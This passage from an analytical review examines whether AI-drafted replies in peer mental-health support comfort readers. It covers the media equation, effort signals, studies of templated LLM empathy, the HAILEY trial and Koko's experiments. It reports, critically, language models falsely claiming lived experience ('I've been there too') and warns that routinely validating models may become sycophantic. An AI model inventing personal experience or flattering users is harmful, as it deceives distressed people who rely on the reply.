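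The theory's most practical prediction is about disclosure. Reeves and Nass wrote that people accept media as real "absent a significant warning". A small grey note saying that AI drafted a reply should therefore have little effect on a tired person seeking support. Experiments in which people see a label and immediately rate the message would exaggerate the effect of labels on a real service. But labels could matter more than the theory predicts, because people in distress may think harder than usual about whether anyone cares, and they can reread a reply as often as they like.

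This prediction is also hard to disprove. If a label has a lasting effect, a defender can say that readers were paying attention to it, and if it has none, that they weren't. A fair test would have to vary how noticeable the label is and check separately, perhaps a day later, whether readers remember who wrote the reply.

### A message as evidence of effort

On a rival account, people value a supportive message because it shows that someone devoted attention and effort to them. According to The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), the psychologist Anat Perry told an audience that "empathy is hard work" and that people value seeing someone invest time and mental and emotional effort in listening to them. Some defenders of AI empathy partly agree. One, writing for the Rotman School of Management, allows that people may feel most cared for when someone "willingly made the effort".

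A button that drafts replies could make warm replies more common but weaker evidence that the sender cares. As a hypothetical example, suppose half the supporters on a service care a great deal about the post they are reading. Writing a warm reply takes ten minutes, and 80% of the supporters who care do it, compared with 20% of the others. A seeker who gets a warm reply can then be 80% sure that the sender cares. Now the service adds a button that writes equally warm replies, and 90% of those who care send one, along with 80% of those who don't. A seeker who knows about the button can then be only about 53% sure that the sender of a warm reply cares.

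This account predicts that people will think less of someone who hands the writing over to a machine, and research supports it. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies with 3,935 British participants. Participants thought people who used AI for personal messages were lazier, less caring, less authentic and less trustworthy, even when those people finished the message themselves, had good reasons for using AI and were honest about it. They were far less critical of people who used AI to write code or organise a schedule. Claessens and colleagues concluded that participants objected partly because AI saved the sender time, but also because they took its use as a sign that the sender cared less.

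Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, measured perceived effort more directly. Participants chose whether to receive replies from a person or an AI, and always knew which had written the reply. In one of the four studies, with 196 students, each extra point of perceived effort on a five-point scale went with about 1.1 extra points of feeling heard on a seven-point scale if a person had written the reply, and about 0.7 if an AI had. This fits the idea that effort matters, especially when it comes from a person.

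But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than people had put into theirs. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some participants may have answered as if the AI were human, and that others may have seen effort in the text without considering that the AI found it easy. Participants may also have credited any reply they liked with more effort, in which case perceived effort would be a result of feeling heard, not a cause of it. Either way, readers seem to judge effort partly from the text itself. The effort account therefore also depends on what readers notice, because an AI label may not reduce perceived effort much unless it makes them think about how the reply was written.

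Research at Ohio State University suggests that people often put more work into refining AI-assisted messages than into messages they write alone. A seeker might benefit from that effort without seeing it. For example, a supporter who has read a post carefully is more likely to notice a misunderstanding in the draft. Similarly, *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, gives the example of a parent whose empathy for a child has value whether or not the child recognises it as genuine.

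### Four familiar cases

Long before AI drafting, people sent each other words they hadn't written, and most readers will have a view about when this is acceptable.

People may be touched by a signed greeting card even though they know a stranger wrote the verse for thousands of buyers. The effort account seems to explain this better than the media equation does, because a friend remembered the date, chose the card and signed it. If the recipient were only responding to the warm verse without thinking about the card company, as the media equation suggests, the same card should be almost as touching from a dentist's mailing system. Hancock and colleagues raise a similar doubt about automated birthday wishes on social networks, where software also tracks the date. A supporter who generates several drafts and picks the one that suits the seeker is doing something like choosing a card, but sending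 the first draft unread is closer to the dentist's automated mailing.

In the six studies by Claessens and colleagues, which Vannoy and colleagues also review, participants thought less of people who had help writing bereavement cards, love letters and apologies, even if the help came from another person. A theory about machines doesn't explain why a widow would mind learning that her nephew's friend wrote his condolence letter, because a person wrote every word. Participants thought even less of people who had help from AI, but the penalty was smaller if the writer had used AI because they wanted to write something thoughtful.

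Bingjie Liu and colleagues, who asked participants to imagine getting a message from a friend, found a smaller difference between AI and human help. According to Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023), how much effort participants thought the friend had made and how satisfied they felt with the relationship did not differ significantly between the two. That doesn't prove AI and human help are equally harmful, but it suggests that much of the damage comes from handing over the work, whether to a machine or a person.

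These findings may not carry over fully to peer support, because friends and relatives owe each other more than strangers do. Wei, Kang and Liu's *What if I Use Help for This?* starts from the idea that close relationships require sincere effort, and that outside help might make this effort fall short of what is expected. A volunteer on a support app has no such duty, so a seeker may be grateful that a stranger replied at all and less inclined to ask how the reply was written.

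A translated message is the hardest of the four for a simple effort account to explain. Translation software produces every word the recipient reads and saves the sender years of language study, far more work than the nephew avoided. Yet people widely accept it, according to Hancock and colleagues. Vannoy and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI help with an apology harmed perceived sincerity and forgiveness more when the AI composed the whole apology than when it translated it or corrected its grammar. The effort account can explain this only if it counts the effort of thinking about the recipient rather than labour in general, because the sender of a translated message has still worked out what to say to this person. The media equation offers no obvious way to distinguish a translation from a composition with the same wording.

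Both accounts predict that nobody will mind a spell-checked message. Hancock and colleagues say it would seem "absurd" to require a message to declare that software had corrected it. This case can't help decide between the accounts, but it shows that a rule requiring supporters to disclose any AI involvement would cover a lot of help that readers don't care about.

The effort account explains the cases better than the media equation does if "effort" means attention to the recipient. It explains why a card can be sincere and a friend's letter can disappoint, though neither involves a machine. The media equation could still hold for the first few seconds, when a seeker reads kind words and feels better before thinking about where they came from.

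### The supporter and the drafting tool

The supporter is in much the same position as the participants in the original experiments. If the media equation is right, supporters should be polite to the tool. They might rate it more kindly when the tool itself collects the feedback, or hesitate to reject its suggestions bluntly. They should also cooperate with it, particularly if its writing is friendly and it seems to be on their side.

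A peer supporter defers to the AI when they accept its wording instead of judging for themselves what the recipient needs to hear. Deference doesn't follow from courtesy or cooperation, because people can be polite to a colleague, work well with them and still ignore their advice.

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tested something close to the missing step. They gave 56 students the desert survival task that Shechtman and Horowitz later used. Each student ranked the items, compared the ranking with a computer's, which always differed, and then ranked the items again. The experimenters told some students that they and the "blue computer" were both on the blue team, and told others that they would work as individuals. Separately, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would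 count.

The team name made no detectable difference. Students who expected to share an evaluation with the computer thought its information was friendlier and of better quality, and they moved their rankings significantly closer to the computer's. So calling a drafting tool a "teammate" may do little, but supporters might conform more if they felt they would succeed or fail with the tool. Signing the reply could create some of that feeling, because the seeker will judge the supporter by what the tool wrote. But the experiment doesn't show that the students conformed for social reasons. It had no group that read the same advice on a printed sheet, and people may take any advice more seriously when their mark depends on it.

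Supporters could also accept drafts for reasons unrelated to treating software as a social being. The simplest is that sending a draft is quicker and easier than writing a reply, so supporters should accept more drafts when they are tired or have many posts to answer. Another is anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgements towards it, which would influence even a supporter who deletes the draft and starts again. Hancock and colleagues similarly suggest that ready-made answers in e-mail programs may prime a sender's wording whether or not the sender picks one. In texting experiments that Vannoy and colleagues review, suggested replies affected the emotional tone of conversations even after the researchers excluded the AI-generated text from the analysis.

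Low confidence could have the same result. A supporter who is afraid of saying the wrong thing, like some of the Reddit users mentioned earlier, may trust a fluent draft over their own instincts. If so, deference should be greatest among new supporters and on subjects the supporter has no experience of.

A study could separate these causes from a social response by showing supporters identical drafts in two forms, as suggestions from a friendly, named assistant and as plain text already in the reply box. If supporters defer because they treat the tool as a social partner, they should accept more drafts from the assistant. If they defer to save effort, because the draft anchors them, or because they are unsure of themselves, the form should make little difference.

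### What to look for in the evidence

Both accounts predict that unlabelled drafts will comfort people, and both are consistent with a label doing some harm. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review, describes both effects in the research so far. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need to know whether the harm fades when readers stop thinking about the label, and whether it shrinks when they learn that the supporter put effort into the reply.

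The accounts also make different predictions about replies that supporters later write without AI. Perry worries, in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), that the more people rely on AI, "the more our words risk feeling hollow". On a service where AI drafting is common, seekers might doubt unaided replies too, an effect called authorship spillover here. The effort account predicts this effect, because seekers who can't tell which replies took effort have less reason to value any of them. Neither account offers much basis for predicting whether supporters' own writing will improve or worsen, which depends on what they learn from reading and editing drafts.

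| Kind of reply | Media equation | Effort account |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled text | Comforts, because the wording is warm | Comforts, because the seeker assumes that the supporter spent time on it |
| Labelled text | Comforts less while the seeker is thinking about the label, then recovers | Continues to comfort less, unless the seeker learns that the supporter took trouble over it |
| Jointly written text | Depends on how warm the final wording is, whoever wrote each part | Depends on how much thought the seeker believes the supporter put in |
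| Later unaided writing | Comforts as much as a draft with equally warm wording | Comforts more than a labelled draft if the seeker believes it is unaided, but loses value if the seeker doubts every reply |

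## Why unlabelled machine replies rate higher, and the template they share

Researchers have compared unlabelled human and machine replies many times, usually in much the same way. They take a real request for help, get one answer from a person and another from a language model, and ask people who don't know which is which to rate the empathy in each. The language model's answer usually gets the higher rating.

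The psychologist Desmond Ong and colleagues pooled 19 comparisons for their review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, and all 19 favoured AI. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which Ong also worked on, reports that the average advantage was 0.54 standard deviations. With an advantage of that size, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 65% of the time.

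*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies of healthcare questions, and AI scored higher in 13. The average advantage was larger here, at 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. But the results ranged from about one standard deviation in favour of human dermatologists to about two in favour of GPT-4 answering patients' complaints, so the average is a poor guide to the result on any particular service. A newer review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reached a similar conclusion from eight studies of empathy, but at least two of them are also in Howcroft and colleagues' review.

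### Who wrote the replies and who judged them

Few of the human writers were peer supporters. The studies Ong reviewed included physicians, therapists and trained crisis responders, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Howcroft and colleagues' review covers surgeons, cancer doctors, nurses, mental health professionals and hospital staff who handle complaints. In one of the best-known studies in that review, clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to be empathic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' answers on a public forum. A doctor who answers a stranger's medical question for free may focus almost entirely on getting the medicine right. Because peer supporters are usually trying to comfort someone, the gap between their replies and a machine's might be smaller.

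The AI's advantage might also be smaller when the human writer knows the reader. Clinicians answered their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies. The clinicians did better than ChatGPT in one of these, and in the other GPT-4's advantage was 0.48, about half the average. Two studies are too few to settle this, but most peer supporters know only what is in the post, so they lack the knowledge that may have helped these clinicians.

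The raters in Howcroft and colleagues' 15 studies were clinicians, students, members of the public, or patients standing in for the person who had asked, and none of them rated an answer to their own question. Fourteen of the studies used unvalidated measures of empathy, usually a single question. The ratings are therefore closer to a measure of the empathy a reply expresses than of what a support seeker feels. For example, an outside rater can check that a reply to the post about Dana's accounts mentions the crying in the car park, but can't tell whether the person who cried wanted a stranger to bring it up.

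### Length and averaging

*Empathy AI in healthcare* notes that longer replies tend to get higher ratings for compassion. Language models write long replies unless prompted to be brief. In one study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full answers scored significantly higher for empathy than those of plastic surgery staff, but its brief answers didn't.

Length can't fully explain the higher ratings, though. Gueorguieva and colleagues asked 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field to answer Reddit posts as if they were a close friend of the poster. Their replies averaged 234 words, as long as GPT-4 Turbo's and much longer than those of two other models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Yet 500 raters gave the human replies an average of 3.71 out of 5 for empathy, while the three models' averages were between 4.14 and 4.20.

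Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, suggests in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) that the models benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses at the weight of an animal at a livestock fair, and their average was very close to the actual weight. A language model learns from supportive messages written by a great many people, and Thornton thinks this averages out individual mistakes in the same way.

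His comparison explains why a model's reply is rarely tactless. It explains less well why the reply would suit a particular person, because the animal at the fair had a single true weight, while two people who post about overwork may need to hear different things. Averaging should also make replies similar, and Gueorguieva and colleagues set out to measure how similar they are.

### Ten tactics

Gueorguieva and colleagues divide supportive replies into ten kinds of move, which they call tactics. The examples below are invented answers to the post about Dana's accounts.

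| Tactic | Letter | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | States their own feelings or reaction | "I'm so sorry." |
| Validation | V | Treats the seeker's feelings as normal or justified | "Anyone would be worn out." |
| Paraphrasing | P | Restates the seeker's situation or feelings | "You've been covering two jobs since March." |
| Empowerment | E | Praises the seeker's strength, worth or ability | "You've done brilliantly to keep it all going." |
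| Reappraisal | R | Offers another way to see the situation | "They're short of staff, and that isn't your fault." |
| Advice | A | Suggests something to do | "Ask for a hiring date." |
| Information | I | Gives a fact or points to a resource | "Tiredness makes it harder to concentrate." |
| Self-disclosure | | Describes their own experience | "I had this at my last job." |
| Assistance | | Offers to help personally | "Message me any time." |
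| Questioning | | Asks about the seeker's feelings or situation | "Does your manager know?" |

Coders labelled phrases instead of whole sentences, because one sentence often contains two tactics. In "I'm sorry that you've been feeling stuck", the first three words are emotional expression and the rest is paraphrasing. If the same tactic appeared twice in a row, they counted it once. Each reply became a string of letters, one for each tactic, such as XPVA, and the team looked for patterns in the strings.

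They described the patterns with regular expressions, a notation for searching text. The shortest version of the template is `^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`. The `^` marks the start of the reply, square brackets mean "any of these", `?` makes the item before it optional, and `+` means one or more. A reply fits if it opens with an optional "I'm so sorry", continues with any mixture of paraphrasing and validation, perhaps adds some feeling or praise, and then moves on to advice, information or more paraphrasing.

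The longest version adds `[VXER]+[AIP]+` twice, which means two more rounds of reassurance followed by practical suggestions. A shorter reply still counts towards it if an earlier version matches the whole reply. Self-disclosure, assistance and questioning have no letters in the table because the template doesn't include them.

### One reply coded by hand

The fully drafted reply about Dana's accounts has five phrases to label:

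- "It sounds like you've been doing two jobs since March, and this morning it all caught up with you" is paraphrasing (P).
- "Anyone would find that hard" is validation (V).
- "and it says nothing about how good you are" is reappraisal (R). The closest example in the codebook is "It wasn't your fault".
- "Could you ask your manager for a hiring date, and which accounts can wait until then?" is advice (A) in the form of a question, although a strict coder might label "Could you" separately as questioning.
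- "I'm here if you want to talk" is assistance.

The string is P, V, R, A and then assistance. The reply doesn't fit the template because the first two letters match `[PV]+`, but advice, information or more paraphrasing must come next, and the third letter is R.

Another coder might reasonably read the third phrase as reassurance and label it validation. The two Vs would then merge, leaving P, V, A and assistance. The short version would match the first three of these four units, or 75% of the reply. The reply still wouldn't match the longest version, because it ends with an offer to talk. Without that offer, the whole reply would fit.

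The unaided reply, which begins "Same thing at my last job", fails at its first phrase because that phrase is self-disclosure.

A single debatable label can therefore decide whether a reply fits the template. Gueorguieva and colleagues compared the strings that different coders produced for the same reply and found that turning one into the other took 3.68 changes on average, in strings about 10.6 units long. This disagreement matters more for judging a single reply than for percentages based on hundreds of replies.

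### How many replies fit

The first study used 290 replies from the psychology graduates and 303 from the three models. In the second, the team took 1,000 Reddit posts and compared each post's top-voted comment of at least 100 words with replies from later versions of the same models.

| Writer | Replies that fit the shortest version | Replies that fit the longest version | Share of each fitting reply that the longest version covers |
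|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology graduates (first study) | 61% | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit users (second study) | 12% | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88% | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 62% | 60% | 81% |

The team built the template from the first study, so the second is the fairer test. The template still fit reasonably well there, with between 60% and 83% of the models' replies matching its longest version. However, the labels were less reliable because another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned them. Its agreement with the human coders averaged 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was only 0.45 for reappraisal.

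The 6% for Reddit users is low partly because one personal story in the opening lines is enough to disqualify a reply, and 68.2% of the Reddit comments contained self-disclosure. So part of the gap between people and models comes from people talking about themselves. Reddit users may also have a template of their own, such as a story followed by advice, but Gueorguieva and colleagues don't report one. The first study is better evidence that people vary more, because only 17.2% of the graduates' replies contained self-disclosure and most of their replies still didn't fit the models' template.

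The prompt specified replies of 100 to 150 words, while messages on Koko, a peer support service, average about forty. A forty-word draft has room for little more than the template's opening moves, so the longest version of the template may hardly ever apply on such a service.

The six models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The share of replies that fit the template fell from 90% for Qwen2.5 to 60% for Qwen3, although the switch to automatic coding may explain some of the drop. If one new release can change the figure that much, a service would need to test the model it uses.

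### What the models left out

None of the 303 model replies in the first study contained self-disclosure. Questions appeared in only 10.9% of Llama 3.1's replies, 5.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's and about 1% of Qwen2.5's. Offers of personal help were just as uncommon, so "I'm here if you want to talk" is the least typical line in the invented draft.

The lack of questions may matter most when a post is worrying or unclear. Gueorguieva and colleagues print GPT-4 Turbo's reply to someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. The reply opens with sorrow, describes the person's passion for the game as understandable, and lists six numbered strategies, beginning with time limits and ending with professional help. It includes no questions about the self-harm. A volunteer who sent this draft unchanged would give sensible general advice without finding out whether the person was safe.

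### Whether a template is a fault

Gueorguieva and colleagues say that "templated" is a description, not a criticism. People use templates too, and readers often welcome them. Hardly anyone objects to "I'm sorry for your loss" because thousands of others have written it. The order of the models' template is also sensible, since people generally take advice better from someone who has first shown they understand the problem. Counselling courses teach similar techniques, which may be why 40% of the graduates' replies fitted the longest version of the template, though the researchers admit that some of the graduates may have used AI.

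A template that works well once may become less effective with repetition. Each rater in the first study read only four to eight replies by a mixture of people and models, so they had little chance to tire of the models' template. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect regular users to notice the pattern, though they didn't test this. Suppose the person who posted about Dana's accounts gets five AI-drafted replies, and each one restates the post, calls the feelings understandable and suggests talking to the manager. Even if the first is a comfort, the fifth adds almost nothing. Five unaided replies would probably be clumsier, but they might describe different experiences of the same problem.

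A template can also fail a single reader whose post calls for something else. Validation suits someone who blames themselves for being overworked, but it could harm someone who wants support for a plan to confront an ex-partner at night. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models that routinely validate users may become sycophantic, tending to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

An older study of crisis counselling shows how skilled people handle stock phrases. In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) analysed a year of conversations from a text-message service, long before volunteers could ask a language model for a draft. The service asked people afterwards whether they felt better, the same or worse, and about a fifth answered. The team compared how the 40 counsellors with the best results and the 40 with the worst replied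 to nearly identical opening messages.

The more successful counsellors used several stock moves more often. They checked their understanding with phrases such as "that sounds like" in 12.6% of replies, compared with 4.1% for the others. They also more often thanked the person for getting in touch and asked about suicidal thoughts. Yet their replies were less generic overall. Althoff and colleagues counted how many other replies used similar words, and found fewer close matches for the successful group. These counsellors also repeated less of the person's own wording, whereas almost every model reply contained paraphrasing. They seem to have followed the conventions while adding something specific to the person.

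The results from Althoff and colleagues are weak evidence that AI drafts are bad because they are templated. They measured overlap in wording, so a model that made the same moves in different words each time would look original. Their result also concerns counsellors rather than individual conversations. Replies in conversations that ended well were not significantly less generic than replies in those that ended badly. Perhaps the help comes from the attention behind the words, as with therapists, and a drafting tool couldn't supply that attention by varying its phrasing.

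### Drafts that claim an experience

A service that wants its drafts to sound less like a template could tell the software to write more like a peer. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers prompted three models to reply as peers would to posts by people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, then compared the output with real replies from two online communities.

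In 1,000 of the real replies, Goel and colleagues found that carers used their own stories in seven ways: to show that they had been through the same thing, to pass on advice, to explain the care system, to warn of dangers, to ease guilt, to give permission to set limits, and to keep someone company in grief. These stories often offer information as well as warmth. In one paraphrased example, a family thought turning off the stove would keep the mother safe, until she found another way to use it, so a reader learns that this precaution can fail. The nearest equivalent from GPT-4o-mini was praise for a carer's "instincts to protect her" from scams, which is kind but gives the carer nothing new to act on.

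GPT-4o-mini mostly avoided claiming experience and used phrases such as "many caregivers share these feelings". MedGemma, a medical model, kept to reflecting the carer's feelings. But Llama 3.1 sometimes wrote "I've been in similar situations" or "I've been there too". Goel and colleagues give examples of these claims but don't say how common they were. A larger version of Llama 3.1 had made no such claims in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, even though its prompt began by calling it a peer supporter. So even if one version of a model doesn't invent experience, a service can't assume that another version won't.

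Goel and colleagues studied replies from an AI, but the problem is worse when a person sends an AI's draft as their own. Someone who knows they are reading a chatbot's words can work out that it has never cared for a parent. The same sentence could easily be true if it came from a volunteer, so the seeker has no reason to doubt it. They may follow the volunteer's advice because of it, or write back to ask how the volunteer got through it. A volunteer who never had the experience must then invent more or admit that the sentence was false.

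"I've been in similar situations" will sometimes be true. A volunteer whose father had dementia could honestly send it, although the software wrote it without knowing about the father. Even then, it is a poor substitute for an account of what happened to him. The sentence is harder to judge when the volunteer's experience is less similar to the seeker's. A volunteer who once looked after a grandmother for a fortnight might leave it in, and a seeker in their sixth year of caring might feel misled if they knew.

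Goel and colleagues recommend that AI systems help people find and share real stories and never make them up. This should be easier for a drafting tool than for a chatbot, because the person sending the reply has experiences of their own. The tool could prompt the volunteer with "Has anything like this happened to you?" and put the answer into the draft in the volunteer's own words. Volunteers with nothing to add could leave the story out, or say that they haven't been through the same thing themselves.

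## Two systems tried with peer supporters: HAILEY and Koko

In most of the rating studies, a machine wrote the whole reply and nobody edited it. With HAILEY and Koko, peer supporters could change or reject what the software wrote. Researchers tested HAILEY in a randomised trial, but the people who had written the posts never saw the replies. Koko tested its system on a live service with thousands of users but published very little about the results.

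### How HAILEY works

The question "Would you like some help with your response?" appears above the supporter's reply box. If the supporter clicks on it, HAILEY uses the seeker's post and whatever the supporter has typed so far to suggest sentences to add or replacements for existing ones. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a seeker's job is getting more stressful every day, and the supporter has typed "Don't worry! I'm there for you." HAILEY suggests changing "Don't worry!" to "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. The supporter can accept either suggestion with one click, edit it, or load a different set of suggestions.

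HAILEY was designed for supporters to write something first and then ask for help. But they could also click for help while the box was empty, and then they got a first draft instead of an edit. Sharma and colleagues include two examples of this in their supplement.

The suggestions come from PARTNER, a program the same team built on GPT-2, an early language model. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a score for each result and gradually learns which actions score well. PARTNER's actions were edits to the sentences of a reply. According to *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, edits scored well if the result was empathic, fluent, coherent and specific to the post, and if the program didn't keep making the same changes. It also learned to stop when no more changes were needed.

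The team scored empathy with the six-point classifier they had developed on TalkLife replies. On a rough reading of Sharma and colleagues' scale, the reply to the stressed worker would rise from 1 point to 3, because "It must be a real struggle!" describes what the seeker is going through. The question about the boss is really advice, so it shouldn't add any points.

### A gain of 0.29 points

The trial ran from April to September 2021 with 300 TalkLife users. Sharma and colleagues recruited them through a pop-up that appeared just after they replied to someone on TalkLife, but ran the trial on a separate site for safety. Each participant answered ten old TalkLife posts, after the team had filtered out those about suicide and self-harm. The team randomly assigned 139 people to have access to HAILEY and 161 to write alone. Both groups first read a short guide to empathy with examples of good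 replies. Participants' replies averaged 26 words.

Fifty other TalkLife users then compared pairs of replies to the same post. They found the reply written with HAILEY more empathic in 46.9% of pairs and the unaided reply more empathic in 37.4%, and judged the rest equal. Excluding ties, they rated the reply written with HAILEY more empathic about 56% of the time.

The classifier gave replies written with HAILEY an average of 1.77 out of 6, compared with 1.48 for unaided ones. Sharma and colleagues correctly report this as a 19.6% increase in empathy, but the 0.29-point difference sounds large as a percentage only because the starting score was low. The average would rise by about as much if two in every seven replies gained one point, for instance by adding a vague question such as "What happened?"

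The supplement gives scores for three other sets of replies, which help to put the gain in perspective.

| Who wrote the replies | Average score out of 6 |
|---|---|
| TalkLife users, when the posts first appeared | 1.11 |
| Trial participants without AI | 1.48 |
| Trial participants with HAILEY | 1.77 |
| PARTNER alone | 2.10 |
| Trial participants who could see the classifier's scores | 2.24 |

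Participants who wrote without AI scored 0.37 points higher than the people who had originally answered the same posts, a bigger difference than HAILEY made. They had just read the guide and been asked for empathy, and people who volunteer for such a study may care more than most about replying well. We can't tell from these figures how much each factor contributed. Sharma and colleagues interpret the figures as a sign that HAILEY would help more on the real service, where supporters get no guide. The figures could equally mean that a page of good examples would provide much of the same benefit.

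The last row of the table shows why the classifier's scores should be treated with caution. Thirty extra participants got no suggested sentences but could ask to see how the classifier rated their draft. They had the highest average score, yet raters preferred their replies only 37.9% of the time, compared with 47.8% for replies written with HAILEY. Some of them had probably learned to write in ways the classifier scored highly. PARTNER was also trained using this classifier, so its suggestions were bound to score well. The raters' preferences are therefore better evidence that HAILEY improved the replies, although they show only a modest improvement.

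Even that result is a little less certain than it looks, because the statistical tests treat the 3,000 replies as independent, although each participant wrote ten of them. The team also left out everyone who quit before the end, and people may have quit for different reasons depending on whether they had the tool.

### Who gained most

At the end of the trial, 91 participants said they had found writing the replies challenging or stressful. In this group, the average score was 1.25 without HAILEY and 1.74 with it, a gain of 0.49 points. Among the others, it was 1.60 without and 1.79 with, a gain of 0.19. With HAILEY, people who struggled scored almost as high as those who didn't. This is the best argument for the tool, because people who find replying hard may otherwise not reply at all.

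However, participants rated the difficulty after using the tool, so it may have changed their answers. Someone who would have struggled alone might have found the task easy with HAILEY's help and been counted among those who didn't report difficulty. A question about experience, asked at the start of the trial, avoids this problem, and the results support the idea that beginners gain most. Scores were 33.7% higher with HAILEY among the 95 people with no experience of online peer support, and 12.5% higher among the rest.

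HAILEY also seemed to help as people got tired. Between the first five replies and the last five, scores fell by 26% among participants writing alone and by 5% among those with HAILEY. Sharma and colleagues think the tool relieved the strain of being empathic again and again. But scores would also have held up if tired participants had accepted more suggestions while paying less attention to the posts.

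### What supporters did with the suggestions

Sharma and colleagues could sort 116 of the 139 people who had access to HAILEY into clear patterns of use. Twenty-six of them (22.4%) never asked for a suggestion, even though the instructions strongly recommended always checking. Seven asked once, 65 asked often, and 18 asked on every post. Only three of those 18 (2.6% of the 116) used the suggestions every time.

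Of the 65 people who asked for suggestions often, 42 used them directly by clicking "Insert" or "Replace", 12 reworded them, and 11 looked at them but used none. The paper reports that 64.6% of participants used suggestions directly, but this percentage covers only those 65 people. The 42 are just over a third of the 116.

Sharma and colleagues conclude from the 2.6% that supporters did not rely too much on the AI. But they define reliance so strictly that someone who pasted in suggestions on nine posts out of ten wouldn't meet the definition. The figures also don't show whether a supporter chose a sentence carefully or clicked without thinking.

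Participants who had the tool but never asked it for help averaged only 1.13, while those in the group without the tool averaged 1.48. The non-users therefore probably scored low mainly because they were less interested in the task. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, but also suggest that asking for help could have benefited these participants.

Some participants seem to have used HAILEY to find words for something they wanted to say. One wrote that it "gave me a point to start my own response", and another said that sometimes it only suggested a direction and "I was able to word it my way". A third complained that the suggestions would "consistently assume I've been through the same thing". A supporter who accepted such a suggestion would have claimed an experience they never had, as Llama 3.1 did when Goel and colleagues asked it to write like a peer.

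Participants flagged 2.9% of HAILEY's suggestions as inappropriate or unsafe, mostly because they were irrelevant, but one read "It's a bad face". The self-harm filter also missed a post that spelled "cut" with spaces between the letters. A newer language model would probably make fewer such mistakes and write better suggestions, so the size of HAILEY's effect in 2021 is a poor guide to what a tool could do now.

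### What the raters knew, and what nobody asked

Nobody told the raters which replies had involved AI, but they knew that some might have, because after comparing each pair they had to say whether a human, a computer or both had written each reply. They judged 69.6% of the unaided replies to be human writing, compared with 65.4% of those written with HAILEY and 36.5% of those PARTNER wrote alone.

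Raters liked PARTNER's own replies about as much as the ones that supporters wrote with HAILEY. So the supporters' involvement made the replies seem more human, but not more empathic. Sharma and colleagues describe the human-sounding replies as high in "authenticity". Here the word means only that readers took the replies for human writing, not that the supporters meant them. If a seeker would mind that an AI had helped, a reply that hides the help better may be worse for them when they find out.

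The trial could not show how seekers felt about the replies or how they would react to being told about the AI, because the posts were up to nine years old and the seekers never received the replies. Sharma and colleagues call the effect on seekers a vital question for future research. The supporters also knew that no seeker would read their replies, and they might check suggestions more carefully when writing to a real person.

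Sharma and colleagues also didn't ask participants to write again without the tool. They report that 69.8% of those who had used HAILEY felt more confident about giving support afterwards. But they didn't ask the group without it the same question, and that group may also have felt more confident, having read the same guide and practised on the same number of posts.

### Koko's experiment with a robot's name

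In Koko's early experiments, unlike in HAILEY's trial, real seekers judged replies to their own posts. Morris and colleagues describe two such experiments. The first was the 2016 test of recycled replies. For each new post, the software looked for a similar old one and passed on a reply that the original recipient had liked. Users rated 79.2% of these 3,770 recycled replies "ok" or "good", but rated fresh replies from peers significantly higher.

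The ratings may have been lower for two reasons. Some recycled replies were a poor match, such as one that mistook a young man for a girl, and others described a struggle with an eating disorder, which a chatbot can't have had. Users also thought a machine had written the replies, and that belief alone might have lowered the ratings.

To find out, Morris and colleagues ran a second experiment in January 2018 with 1,284 new users. Peers wrote every reply, so the quality should have been the same for everyone. For two-thirds of the users, the chatbot introduced the reply with "Someone replied to your post." It falsely told the rest that the reply was its own: "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning, but here's a thought."

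Users rated 60.6% of the replies "good" when they thought a peer had written them and 51.6% when they thought a robot had. By a rough calculation, the true difference is probably between 3 and 15 percentage points. This difference is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the media equation. Still, users rated about half of the replies good even when they thought a robot had written them, so much of their approval seems to have come from the wording.

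The robot's introduction may have exaggerated the effect. It apologised in advance and began "While you wait for responses", which made the reply sound like a stopgap. Morris and colleagues had hoped that the robot's modesty would make users more forgiving, but they admit that it may have made them more critical. They also couldn't check whether users believed that a robot had written the replies. Controlled experiments have since tested the effect of labels with more neutral wording. Koko next tried a different message, telling users that a person had written the reply with a robot's help.

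### The GPT-3 trial

In October 2022, Koko let supporters ask its chatbot, Koko Bot, to write a reply using OpenAI's GPT-3. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the supporter could edit, send or reject the draft. Koko removed the feature after a few days.

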